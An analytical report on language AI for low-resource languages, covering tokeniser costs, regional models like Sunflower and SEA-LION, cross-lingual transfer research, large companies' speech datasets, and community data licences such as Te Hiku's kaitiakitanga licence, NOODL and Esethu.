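For a hypothetical chat service in Odia, DeepSeek would cost an estimated 7.4 times as much as Sarvam. Sarvam's lower price per token accounts for a factor of 1.9, and its tokeniser for the remaining factor of 3.9. DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, which would remove the first factor but not the second. The estimate assumes that customer chats split into tokens at the same rate as the translated sentences, and that Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokeniser as its public model. It also leaves out the quality of the answers, so the cheaper service may not be better value.

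Extra tokens also make a model take longer to write a reply and reduce how much of a conversation or document it can keep in view at once, as Somide (2026) points out in *The African Language Tax*. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, as in English on an OpenAI tokeniser. At that ratio, a model can hold only about 15% as much Amharic as English. Somide reports a ratio of 7.4 for GPT-5, which uses the same tokeniser, but counts tokens per word instead of comparing the same content.

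A fitted tokeniser can fail on text its designers did not plan for. Sarvam-1, an earlier model, uses almost as few tokens for Bengali as for English, but 7.4 times as many for Urdu. It also uses 55% to 86% more tokens when people write nine of India's languages in Latin letters instead of their own scripts, as many do on their phones.

This advantage is also not exclusive to regional developers. According to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), Khmer and Lao take 10 to 14 times as many tokens as English on the least suitable tokenisers, but Google's Gemma 3 cuts that gap by a factor of two to three. A large company can build a better tokeniser whenever it decides these languages are worth the effort.

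### Dialects and mixed languages

Many people switch between languages within a conversation, use dialect words, or move between formal and casual speech depending on the listener. Kampman and Lovenia expect regional developers to handle this well because those developers know these habits. In their example, a general model might miss the emotional distress of a Filipino patient who describes feeling *sapot*. The developers of Typhoon, a Thai model, deliberately included informal Thai in its training.

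Mixed speech is a promising kind of exclusive data because people seldom write it down, so crawlers cannot collect much of it. Calls to a local clinic or bank contain plenty. If customers agree to let the company use those calls, the third step of the argument could work well, because each call adds speech of a kind the system will have to handle again. Such data may make a large difference, as the South African comparison of read and spontaneous speech suggests.

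Local developers do not always capture everyday speech, though. RobotsMali asked Bambara speakers to avoid French, which made its recordings less like ordinary talk in Bamako. Volunteers who tested Sunflower found that it generally did not understand slang.

The advantage also seems smaller in text. Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, needs 1.28 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser and 1.20 times as many on Sarvam 105B's. The general-purpose tokeniser works well on Hinglish because much of it looks like English. However, Arimbur and colleagues measured only token counts, and a low count doesn't mean that a model interprets the text correctly.

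### Continued training of an open-weight model

A regional developer can avoid most of the cost of building a large model by taking an open-weight one and continuing its pre-training on local text. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for the third version of SEA-LION, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. They tested different mixtures of text in trials of 10 billion tokens each, then trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% were in English and 20% were computer code. The English helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones.

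This training took about six days for the Llama model and ten for the Gemma model. The team then fine-tuned both models on millions of questions and answers, at first mostly in English and later also in Southeast Asian languages. It also merged several versions of each model by combining their internal numbers, which recovered some abilities that earlier stages had weakened.

The current version, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Its training mixture gives less weight to ordinary web text and more to questions and answers, reasoning, code, and sentence pairs translated in both directions, such as Thai to English and English to Thai. In the next stage, the model writes its own answers and a larger, stronger NVIDIA model scores them token by token, so the smaller model learns from its own mistakes.

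SEA-LION supports the claim that a regional team can build on other people's models, but it is weaker evidence that exclusive data gives such a team an edge. Ng and colleagues took most of their pre-training text from open collections and Common Crawl. Models from Google and Alibaba generated about 5 million of the 7.3 million question-and-answer pairs in the second round of fine-tuning. A rival could do much the same, but would find it harder to replace the team's judgement about what to include and its native speakers' help with testing.

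Continued training also carries over the base model's weaknesses. Nemotron's tokeniser needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did, and the developers kept it to avoid retraining the parts of the model that depend on it. They concede that more data cannot fully make up for this inefficiency. Scores in Tamil and Burmese rose sharply after training but remained below those in the other five languages tested. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) finds that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser but about 4.5 times as many on the open-weight Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenisers. Regional developers who choose a base model with an inefficient tokeniser may therefore start at a disadvantage to their competitors.

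Câmara takes this objection further, arguing that many "sovereign" models are only lightly adapted versions of foreign ones, with most of their knowledge and cultural assumptions unchanged. Câmara founded a company that develops its own models, so has an interest in the argument. The argument also applies better to models that were briefly fine-tuned than to SEA-LION, which had 200 billion tokens of further pre-training. But it is hard to dispute for tokenisers. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built on a Mistral model, needs 12.9 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, while the 105B model with Sarvam's own tokeniser needs 1.43 times as many.

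### How Sunbird AI built Sunflower

Sunflower fits the regional developers' case better, because its builders gathered material that a web crawler could not have found. Uganda has about 40 languages, and most have little text online. Sunbird AI began with existing material, including web text, news, Bible translations in 28 languages and its own collection of 25,000 translated sentences. Some of the Bible translations used archaic language, so the team needed other sources of present-day writing and speech.

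The team scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and language guides, and collected dictionaries, proverbs and folklore from community archives and publications. A local radio station, Simba FM, supplied talk shows. The team fine-tuned Whisper to recognise ten Ugandan languages and used it to transcribe more than 500 hours of these shows into training text. This avoided the weeks of manual correction that RobotsMali needed, though presumably it left more errors.

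For the languages with the least text, the team also machine-translated English sentences to make synthetic data. After cleaning and removing duplicates, it had about 750 million characters. Assuming 9,000 words per hour of talk and seven characters per word, the radio transcripts supplied only about 4% of that. They are valuable more for their content than their volume, because callers discussing local affairs use words and expressions that rarely appear in a Bible or a textbook.

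Sunbird AI continued training two Qwen 3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on this text, then fine-tuned them on about 3,000 examples, mostly translations. Early versions sometimes repeated a phrase endlessly or invented facts, so the team trained them further on pairs of good and bad answers. Volunteers tried to make the models fail, and the team wrote new examples to correct the failures. The finished models translated better than the general-purpose models of the time in 24 of the 31 languages tested, but were still well behind GPT-4o on general knowledge.

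Akera and colleagues give three reasons for concentrating on one country. First, its languages share some structures, words and cultural concepts, so what a model learns from one can help it with another. This similarity can also cause errors. When volunteers wrote in Dopadhola, which had little training data, the model sometimes answered in Acholi, a related language with more. Second, people who live in Uganda can visit a publisher, persuade a radio station to share its recordings and find translators through a university. Third, a team that speaks the languages can spot a strange answer immediately instead of waiting for a report from a contractor abroad.

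These reasons make a good case that a local team can collect data a distant company would miss, but a weaker case that it can keep that advantage. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work, and Sunbird AI released the models for anyone to use, so Sunflower was not meant to keep rivals out. A company that wanted exclusive data would have to reach a different agreement with Simba FM, and other radio stations could still sell their recordings to someone else.

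## The case that general-purpose models will close the gap

Builders of general-purpose models can catch up with a team such as Sunbird AI in two ways. Their models can learn more from data in other languages, and so need less Acholi text to write good Acholi. Where the models still need local recordings, the builders can pay people to make them. If both trends continue, a regional developer's data will lose much of its commercial value even if nobody copies it. This may already have happened for some languages. GPT-5.4 played Hakimov and colleagues' dialogue games as well in Maltese as in English.

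### How one language helps another

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. During training, tokens that occur in similar contexts come to have similar numbers, and in a multilingual model this also happens across languages. The Swahili word *mvua* and the English word *rain* can then have similar representations, so the model can use some of what it learned about rain from English when working in Swahili. More carries over between related languages. Indonesian and Malay, for example, share many words and much of their grammar, so training on Indonesian also teaches a model a lot of Malay. Reasoning can carry over too. The steps for working out a loan repayment are the same in every language, so a model that learned them in English mainly needs enough Swahili to read the question and write the answer.

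*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured how much training on one language helps a model predict another. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of two languages, such as Indonesian and Malay, and counted the tokens each model needed to predict Malay as well as a model trained on Malay alone. Since half its tokens are Indonesian, a model that needs twice as many tokens as the Malay-only model has gained nothing from the Indonesian. The Indonesian helped if the model needs fewer than that, and hurt if it needs more. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table.

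English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. A shared script helped more than a shared language family, probably because it gives the two languages tokens in common. But even in pairs that shared a script, the second language did slight harm on average. Urdu and Pashto did worse when paired with any other language in the study. A low-resource language with few close relatives therefore cannot count on much help from other languages.

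### The curse of multilinguality

Languages can harm each other because a model has a fixed number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each language takes up some of this capacity, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to it:

prediction error = E + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^(−0.04) ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so adding languages increases the error unless the model grows. The exponent −0.04 is negative because training on one language also improves the model in others, so each language needs somewhat less data of its own.

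The table shows what a model needs to add languages without performing worse in any of them. The study gives the figures for quadrupling the number of languages, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Number of languages | Model size | Data per language | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.2 times | 17% less | 2.0 times |
| 4 times as many | 1.4 times | 32% less | 3.8 times |
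| 10 times as many | 1.7 times | 47% less | 9.3 times |

A saving of a third is worthwhile for a language with ten billion tokens, but it makes little difference to the 86 African languages with fewer than 10,000. By the same formula, cutting the requirement to a tenth would take more than 4,000 times as many languages.

These figures assume that every language gets an equal share of the training data. Real models train mostly on English, and the study has a second formula that suits them better:

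effective data = tokens in the language + (transfer weight × tokens in each other language)

Text counts for less each time the model sees it again. Counting only a language's own tokens explained 70% of the variation between training runs, and adding tokens from the other languages raised this to 98%.

Even a very small weight could matter. If a token of English were worth only a thousandth of a token of Sango, a trillion tokens of English would count as a billion tokens of Sango, far more than anyone has found. That is a strong argument for the companies that train on the most text. But the formula must fail at some point, because English text can't supply Sango vocabulary, such as the word for a water pump. The experiments also used models of no more than 8 billion parameters and concentrated on widely spoken languages such as English, Hindi and Swahili.

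In the study, which used models of 2 billion parameters, continuing to train an existing multilingual model on one language worked better than starting from scratch until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens. The AfirkaLLM collection has 18.6 billion tokens for 256 languages combined. Developers working on almost any low-resource language are therefore better off building on somebody else's multilingual model. This makes the large companies hard to avoid, but regional developers can benefit from the training those companies have already done wherever the models are open.

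Knowledge of facts transfers less completely. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models on multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. On questions that needed no local knowledge, the models did better in English than in each of the other languages. The average gap is equivalent to a fall from 70% correct in English to 51% in the local language, or to 41% in Telugu and Nepali. On questions about local culture, once the researchers adjusted for the models' weaker command of the local language, that language gave better access to local knowledge than English did in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

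Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often contain more knowledge about a place than their output in its language shows. If so, better fluency would bring out knowledge that general-purpose models already have, and the large builders would need less local data than the models' current scores suggest. But this applies only to knowledge that somebody has written down, and even Nepali has far more text than Sango.

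### A grammar book in the prompt

A model can also use material in its prompt without further training. The best-known test used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written text. Tanzer and colleagues gave models a word list, translated sentences and material from a 500-page grammar, and asked them to translate. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a human one.

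*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports three scores for translation from English into Kalamang: 45.8 for the original system, 57.0 for a linguist, and 59.1 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came later and could take in the whole book at once. The Gemini result was exciting because more than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary.

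A grammar contains both explanations and example sentences, and *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. The study used a smaller Gemini model and chrF++, a variant of the chrF translation measure that also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | Score into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 |
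| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 |
| A few examples | 800 | 38.9 |

Explanations make up about four-fifths of the grammar book, but adding them to the glossed examples raised the translation score by less than one point. A short prompt with a few example sentences did better than the entire book. Aycock and colleagues advise people building translation systems to collect translated sentences before grammatical descriptions. A model would still need data from speakers, but perhaps only a thousand sentences.

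Shaw and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4.1, which scored 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the examples alone and 58.2 with both. They then tried Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad. They gave the model a 373-page grammar, 2,001 translated sentences and a dictionary, but its best scores were 24.3 on new sentences about health and humanitarian aid and 19.2 on sentences built from dictionary words.

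Kanuri speakers also compared the translations with those of native speakers. On a scale where 100% means that judges could not tell the two apart, GPT-4.1 reached at most 35% for meaning and 15% for fluency. In one example, the model translated advice to avoid people shouting in public into Kanuri, and a speaker translated the result back into English as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." The Kalamang test used short, easy sentences, so its scores probably overstate how much a model can learn from a book.

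Newer models can make some use of grammatical rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested this with invented pairs of languages that no model could have seen in training. GPT-5 translated short sentences almost perfectly when the grammar was very small. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached several thousand rules, roughly the size needed to model a human language. Unfamiliar word order caused little trouble, but the model often chose the wrong word or made one up, and it did very badly in Hebrew script with vowel marks.

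Developers can also train a model to translate using dictionaries and grammars. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave small models dictionary entries, translated sentences and passages from grammars, and rewarded them for translations close to a reference translation. They then tested the models on five languages left out of this training, including Kalamang and Wolof. The average chrF score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 18 to 27, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 9.

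A score of 27 is too low for practical use. But the model had become better at using a dictionary for languages it had not practised, which is the kind of improvement that builders of general-purpose models need. If this improvement carries over to much larger models, adding a new language might require only a dictionary and a few hundred good sentences.

### What the large companies are collecting

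Google and Meta have also paid for new speech data on a scale that few regional developers could match.

| Collection | Funder | Languages | Hours released | Hours transcribed | Average transcribed hours per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaani | Google | 105 | 31,255 | 2,043 | 19 |
| WAXAL, speech recognition part | Google | 19 | about 14,100 | about 2,340 | 123 |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | Meta | 348 | about 3,350 | about 3,350 | 10 |

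Project Vaani aims to record 200 hours of speech in each district of India. According to Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data*, people describe pictures in the language they speak at home and name that language themselves, so the labels include varieties such as "Nalgonda style Telugu" that a list of official languages would miss. *VAANI* (2026) reports on the recordings from 165 districts, which average about 189 hours each. That average is close to the target, but the release is only about a fifth of the planned 150,000 hours, and about 93% of it has no transcript. The *Vaani (IISc / ARTPARK)* page on AIKosh, an Indian government data portal, lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows anyone to use the data commercially if they credit the source.

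The WAXAL dataset covers 27 African languages, 19 of them in its speech recognition part. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how five African universities and other organisations collected the data between 2021 and 2024. More than 5,000 people described pictures, and paid local experts transcribed between 10% and 17% of the recordings. Voice actors recorded another 247 hours in studios for building synthetic voices. The African partners kept ownership of the data, but its CC BY 4.0 licence gives them little control over who uses it.

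Meta chose to collect a small amount of speech in each of many languages. *Omnilingual ASR* describes a target of ten speakers per language, with one hour from each. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who talked about questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Some transcribers wrote by hand, and someone else typed up their work later. Meta had different contractors check small samples from 206 languages, and in 20 of those languages they found recordings or transcripts with the wrong language label.

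Meta can work with ten hours of transcribed speech per language because it also had 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. Its model first learned about speech in general by identifying hidden stretches of these recordings, then learned to transcribe from a much smaller transcribed set. The system supports more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Meta also trained a version that uses several transcribed recordings as examples when transcribing a new one. Speakers of an unsupported language can therefore add it by supplying a few examples, although Meta acknowledges that the results are worse than with full training.

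Whether the companies can buy the speech data they lack depends heavily on how much each language needs. At the NaijaVoices price of about $345 an hour, ten hours in each of 7,000 languages would cost about $24 million, which Google or Meta could easily afford. At 500 hours each, the cost would be $1.2 billion. Both figures are probably too low, because that price is for read speech in three large Nigerian languages. Many languages also have too few speakers to record 500 hours at any price. Buying the missing data is therefore realistic only if transfer keeps the amount small.

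All three collections are open, so regional developers can train on them too. More such data should follow if the members of the Gates coalition keep their promises.

### Supported languages and usable ones

People who doubt that the large builders will close the gap point out that a company can list a language as supported long before its product works well in it. OpenAI lists Amharic among Whisper's languages, but when Diack and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3 on Amharic recordings, about half of the transcripts were in the wrong script and the rest contained invented text. The model's average word error rate across the 19 WAXAL languages was 122.5%.

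Fine-tuning on WAXAL reduced that average to 51.2%. Meta's older Massively Multilingual Speech model did best after fine-tuning, at 42.3%, or about two errors for every five words. Some of these errors are harmless spelling differences, and many transcripts keep most of the meaning. All three models tested were also fairly small and open, so the companies' best closed systems may do better. But more than 100 hours of transcribed speech per language did not produce a dependable recogniser, so Meta's ten hours looks optimistic.

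Whisper's error rate in Amharic was still 93% after fine-tuning. Its tokeniser can split a single Amharic letter into several pieces, and the model often failed to put them back together. Google's newer Gemma 3n did not have this problem, and its error rate was 41%. A large company's poor design choice can therefore waste much of the value of local data, while a better one can quickly make the same data far more useful, and the speakers who record the data have no say in these choices.

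For many languages, outsiders cannot easily check how good a product is. Google Translate added Kanuri in 2024, but to test translation into Kanuri on realistic sentences, Shaw and colleagues had native speakers translate two new sets of 1,000 sentences. The available tests may also miss failures. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that several models, including one with 235 billion parameters, scored close to zero on some chains of translations.

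Small languages also depend on a company's willingness to keep spending. The curse of multilinguality adds to the commercial reasons for neglecting them. Quadrupling the number of languages without losing quality takes almost four times as much computation, according to Longpre and colleagues' formula. A company unwilling to pay for this can leave languages out, or include them and accept worse results.

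Open releases reduce this dependence. If Meta loses interest in its speech models, communities can keep using and adapting them, but they would have to find the money and engineers for further improvements themselves. The models range from 300 million parameters, which is small enough for low-power devices, to about 7 billion.

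## The case for open language data and the case for community control

Many people who collect language data do not want any company to own it. Some want it to be free for everyone. Others want speakers to decide who may use it and what those users owe in return.

### Recording once and sharing

Language data costs much more to make than to copy, so supporters of open data want somebody to pay for it once and publish it. Every developer can then build on it, and speakers get better service from whichever product they use.

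Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has collected speech on this principle since 2017 through its Common Voice project. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla publishes the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives the owner's rights, so anyone can use them in a commercial product without asking permission.

By December 2025, Mozilla's Common Voice collection held 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, and volunteers had validated 25,886 of those hours, according to *Release live* (2025). At $100 an hour, the low end of published prices, the validated hours would have cost about $2.6 million. In 2022, only 27 languages had at least 100 hours each, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022).

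How much people record in a language does not depend only on its market size. Mozilla now distributes Common Voice recordings through the Mozilla Data Collective site. The Pashto files there take up 97.8 gigabytes and the English files 87.8. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours for English, so Pashto may have about 4,200 if the files are similarly compressed. Smaller communities struggle to match this. The spontaneous recordings in Serian Bidayuh, a language of Malaysian Borneo, take up 0.2 gigabytes, or perhaps nine hours.

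Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) lists tools that developers have built with Common Voice, including software that detects faked audio, a translation tool for doctors and patients, and a chatbot that explains land rights to women in the Democratic Republic of Congo. None of these developers had to negotiate for the data, which matters most to small projects that could not have paid for it.

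### What Estonia offered Meta

Estonia has made a similar choice with text. The Estonian Language Institute coordinates a national collection that the University of Tartu began in 1998. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced that it was giving Meta free access to almost four billion words (ERR News, *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*). That evening the ministry retitled its press release to say only that Meta was interested in using the open data, and it told the newspaper *Postimees* that it had made no separate deal.

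Meta therefore got no special terms. In ERR News' *EKI*, the institute's director, Arvi Tavast, said that the same conditions apply to every developer and that the state has no way to sell the data. The institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade Meta to take it. Tavast pointed out that Meta's AI budget that year was $60 billion, almost three times Estonia's state budget. If Meta trains a model that writes good Estonian and lets other people use it, Estonia gets something it could never afford to make. The minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued that Estonian will survive only if AI can use it.

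The gift may have been worth less to Meta than the headlines implied, since Tavast thought the major developers had probably already processed much more Estonian than the collection contains. It was also not entirely the state's to give. About 60% of the collection comes from the media, individual texts keep their own legal restrictions, and Tavast could not say for certain who owns the whole. The government also cares who uses it. When asked about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Pakosta was willing to meet its representatives but said that Estonia views countries with different values differently.

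The collection has since grown to 8.03 billion words, towards a target of 15 billion, according to Uiboaed and Aedmaa in *Advancing Language Resources*. They list Meta and the French company Mistral AI as partners, but that doesn't necessarily mean either company has trained a model on the data.

Estonian researchers have benefited from Meta's openness more directly. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of Meta's Llama 3.1 for Estonian. An earlier prototype, tartuNLP's *llama estllm prototype 0825*, used 8.6 billion tokens from the national collection, according to its description, about a quarter of the text used at that stage. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, before the ministry's announcement, so the project shows what a small country can gain from an open model but not what it gains by giving Meta its text.

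Supporters of inclusion also argue that leaving a language out of AI is harmful in itself. For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten people who work on language technology for Serbian. One described the lack of a Serbian model as alienating. Another recalled grant reviewers asking why anyone would build resources for Serbian when "everyone works in English". But these interviewees wanted models trained on Serbian from the start and, for public services, hosted in Serbia. Many people who feel left out would not be satisfied if an American chatbot just got better at their language.

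### Why equal access can have unequal results

Tarkowski (2026) argues in *noodl*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, that open licences often favour the companies with the most computing power, money and staff. Everyone gets the same permission, but these companies can do the most with it. Suppose Meta and a team in Nairobi both download the same 500 hours of speech in an African language. The Nairobi team has a few rented chips. Meta can add the recordings to the 4.3 million hours of speech it already holds and release a product first, which may then fill the market before local developers have finished theirs.

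This is a good argument that open data is not enough, but a weaker one for closing data to everyone, because Meta would still have its other recordings while the Nairobi team might have nothing. Most supporters of community control therefore want different terms for different users.

They also reject the idea that language data is only a raw material. Recordings contain family stories, songs and religious knowledge, and the people who share them may accept some uses and not others. Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar, argued at an internet governance session that communities should own their data and not merely consent to its use, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. Ownership would let communities write the terms of use themselves, whereas consent usually means accepting or refusing terms that somebody else wrote.

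SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that the rise of generative AI led Common Voice communities to ask who benefits when large companies use open datasets. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment.

### Te Hiku Media

The best-known example of community control is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster founded in 1990 in the far north of New Zealand. RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster, describes it as a charity that belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes.

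Decades of radio had left Te Hiku with an archive that no web crawler could have collected. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku set up a project called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori") to automate the work, with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science. It trained a speech recogniser on the archive and on extra clips it asked people to record, and built an online transcription tool, Kaituhi.

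*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites *Time* magazine as reporting that the system is 92% accurate, better than similar attempts by large international companies. If this means the system gets 92 words in 100 right, its word error rate is about 8%, low enough for many practical uses. But Scoop (2024) gives the same 92% for Te Hiku's pronunciation and text-to-speech tools, where it would have to measure something else, so the figure is best treated as a loose indication of accuracy.

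In 2017 Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission ran a campaign that gathered more than 67,000 place names for a pronunciation app. Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) reports that Google then told its partners it could not deliver because its voice platform could not recognise Māori. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, drew lessons about data sovereignty from the episode.

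Once Te Hiku had a working recogniser, large technology companies tried to buy the rights to its data. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that Te Hiku refused. It explained that outsiders had beaten the language out of its speakers' grandparents, and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". A higher price would not have resolved this objection, because a company that bought the data could still have charged Māori people for tools made from their own elders' voices, and Te Hiku would have had no say over how those tools spoke. Jones told Scoop that global companies' tools had lower standards of pronunciation, but that the bigger problem was that no proficient Māori speakers helped to create them.

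Te Hiku instead wrote a licence around *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something on behalf of other people, including later generations, and is not free to sell it as an owner would be. Te Hiku's history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, connects this idea with Māori self-determination and data sovereignty. Under the version of the licence that Te Hiku Media uses for Kaituhi, people who upload recordings remain their guardians, and nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Commercial AI companies protect themselves similarly by forbidding customers to train rival models on their output. The rule also prevents another Māori group from using Kaituhi to build its own model without Te Hiku's agreement.

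Te Hiku accepts similar limits on material it receives. RNZ's conditions for a set of archive recordings prohibit any reuse beyond what the parties have agreed and any financial gain from access to the recordings. The conditions also include a review of whether the resulting tools handle dialects better.

Te Hiku attracted funding and partners despite its refusals. Scoop reported in 2019 that Te Hiku's Papa Reo language platform had won NZ$13 million, with Cambridge University's speech group and Mozilla among the collaborators. Control over its data let Te Hiku choose its partners, but could not keep Māori out of general-purpose models. OpenAI included the language in Whisper, and Te Hiku's page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its article calling Whisper a case study in colonisation.

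### Licences that ask more of some users

Three newer schemes offer communities something between full openness and case-by-case permission. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is a tiered licence for African datasets. The Esethu framework, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, combines a licence with a plan for spending the fees. Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace where the people who provide data choose the terms.

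| Scheme | Who may use the data | Who pays | Who enforces the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | anyone | nobody | no licence terms to enforce |
| NOODL | anyone who gives credit and shares adaptations on the same terms | users in high-income countries, in money or in kind | the dataset's provider |
| Esethu | non-commercial users anywhere; companies by separate agreement | companies that do not count as African | the dataset's stewards |
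| Mozilla Data Collective | whoever the provider allows | the downloader, if the provider sets a price | the provider; Mozilla can close accounts |

Omino and Chijioke Okorie, another legal scholar, led the drafting of the NOODL licence. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms much like those of an ordinary open licence. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing time, training or a role in the project. The licence does not otherwise restrict commercial use.

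Location is a rough guide to power. Tarkowski notes that the extra obligations do not apply to China, so a charity in Wales would have to meet them but a large Chinese company would not. A multinational might also try to qualify for the exemption through a subsidiary in Nairobi. As of April 2026, only one dataset used the licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Its contributors chose the licence in workshops on how to share their data, which gives the decision more legitimacy than a form signed just before recording. Providers can also fill in a "split sheet" that records each person's role and percentage contribution, to show whom to credit and how to divide any benefit.

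*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) defines an African company as one registered and headquartered in an African country, or one based elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. This makes it harder to qualify through a subsidiary. Other companies pay a fee, and the commercial agreement requires the stewards to spend all the proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language.

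The first dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, read by eight paid speakers. Fine-tuning on it cut one model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, although the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year, assuming monthly income that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. That income would total about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for less than two more hours at the original price. The projection must rely on much cheaper recordings or other income.

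Buyers also have a free alternative. The South African part of African Next Voices includes at least 250 hours of isiXhosa speech under a licence that allows use for any purpose, so a foreign company has little reason to pay for ten hours. Vukosi Marivate worked on both projects.

By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets through the Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). Providers can publish openly, allow only research, or approve each request themselves. Those that charge will keep the full price, and the downloader will pay the site an extra 5%. The payment system had not yet launched at that point, so nobody knew how much communities could earn.

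Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) leave enforcement to the data provider. Mozilla may investigate a breach or close an account, but has no duty to monitor how people use the data. The terms also give Mozilla exclusive hosting rights by default, so a community that wants to offer its dataset elsewhere has to opt out.

The Common Voice site lists its recordings as CC0, under which anyone may copy them, but the English datasheet forbids people to re-host or re-share them. Mozilla can perhaps hold its own users to this ban as a condition of downloading, but it would have a much weaker claim against someone who got a copy from another source.

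### Objections and replies

Restrictive terms could leave a language out of the products most people use. An engineer adding 50 languages may skip the ones that require a negotiation. If Meta needed years of persuasion to accept Estonian data for free, most small-language communities cannot expect companies to pay for theirs. Te Hiku did receive offers, but it had a large archive of native speech that companies could not easily replace, whereas crawlers had already collected much of the Estonian text. A community's bargaining power depends on how hard its data is to replace, and few communities have an archive like Te Hiku's.

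Omino replies that the communities behind NOODL do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Without terms they trust, some will publish nothing. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that translated more than 5,000 sentences into the Oshindonga dialect of Oshiwambo. The project did not release the translations because it could find no licence that would benefit the people who made them. A restrictive licence makes more data available if a group would otherwise publish nothing, but less if the group would otherwise have chosen CC0.

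Custom licences are also difficult to combine. NOODL and Esethu's non-commercial licence each require anyone who adapts the data to release the result under that same licence. Somebody who merged datasets under the two licences might therefore have no lawful way to publish the result. African developers, whom both licences are meant to help, would face this problem too. Tarkowski reports that NOODL's creators accept having more licences in return for terms that fit local needs. They would at least need to make NOODL compatible with other such licences.

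A community may have no single body entitled to speak for it. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but people speak Māori throughout New Zealand. About 19 million people speak isiXhosa, and they did not elect the stewards of the Esethu dataset. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that communities working on African language technology have distinct and often conflicting interests. Omino distinguishes the people who keep a language alive from those who build datasets in it, and a researcher in a capital city may have little in common with a village storyteller.

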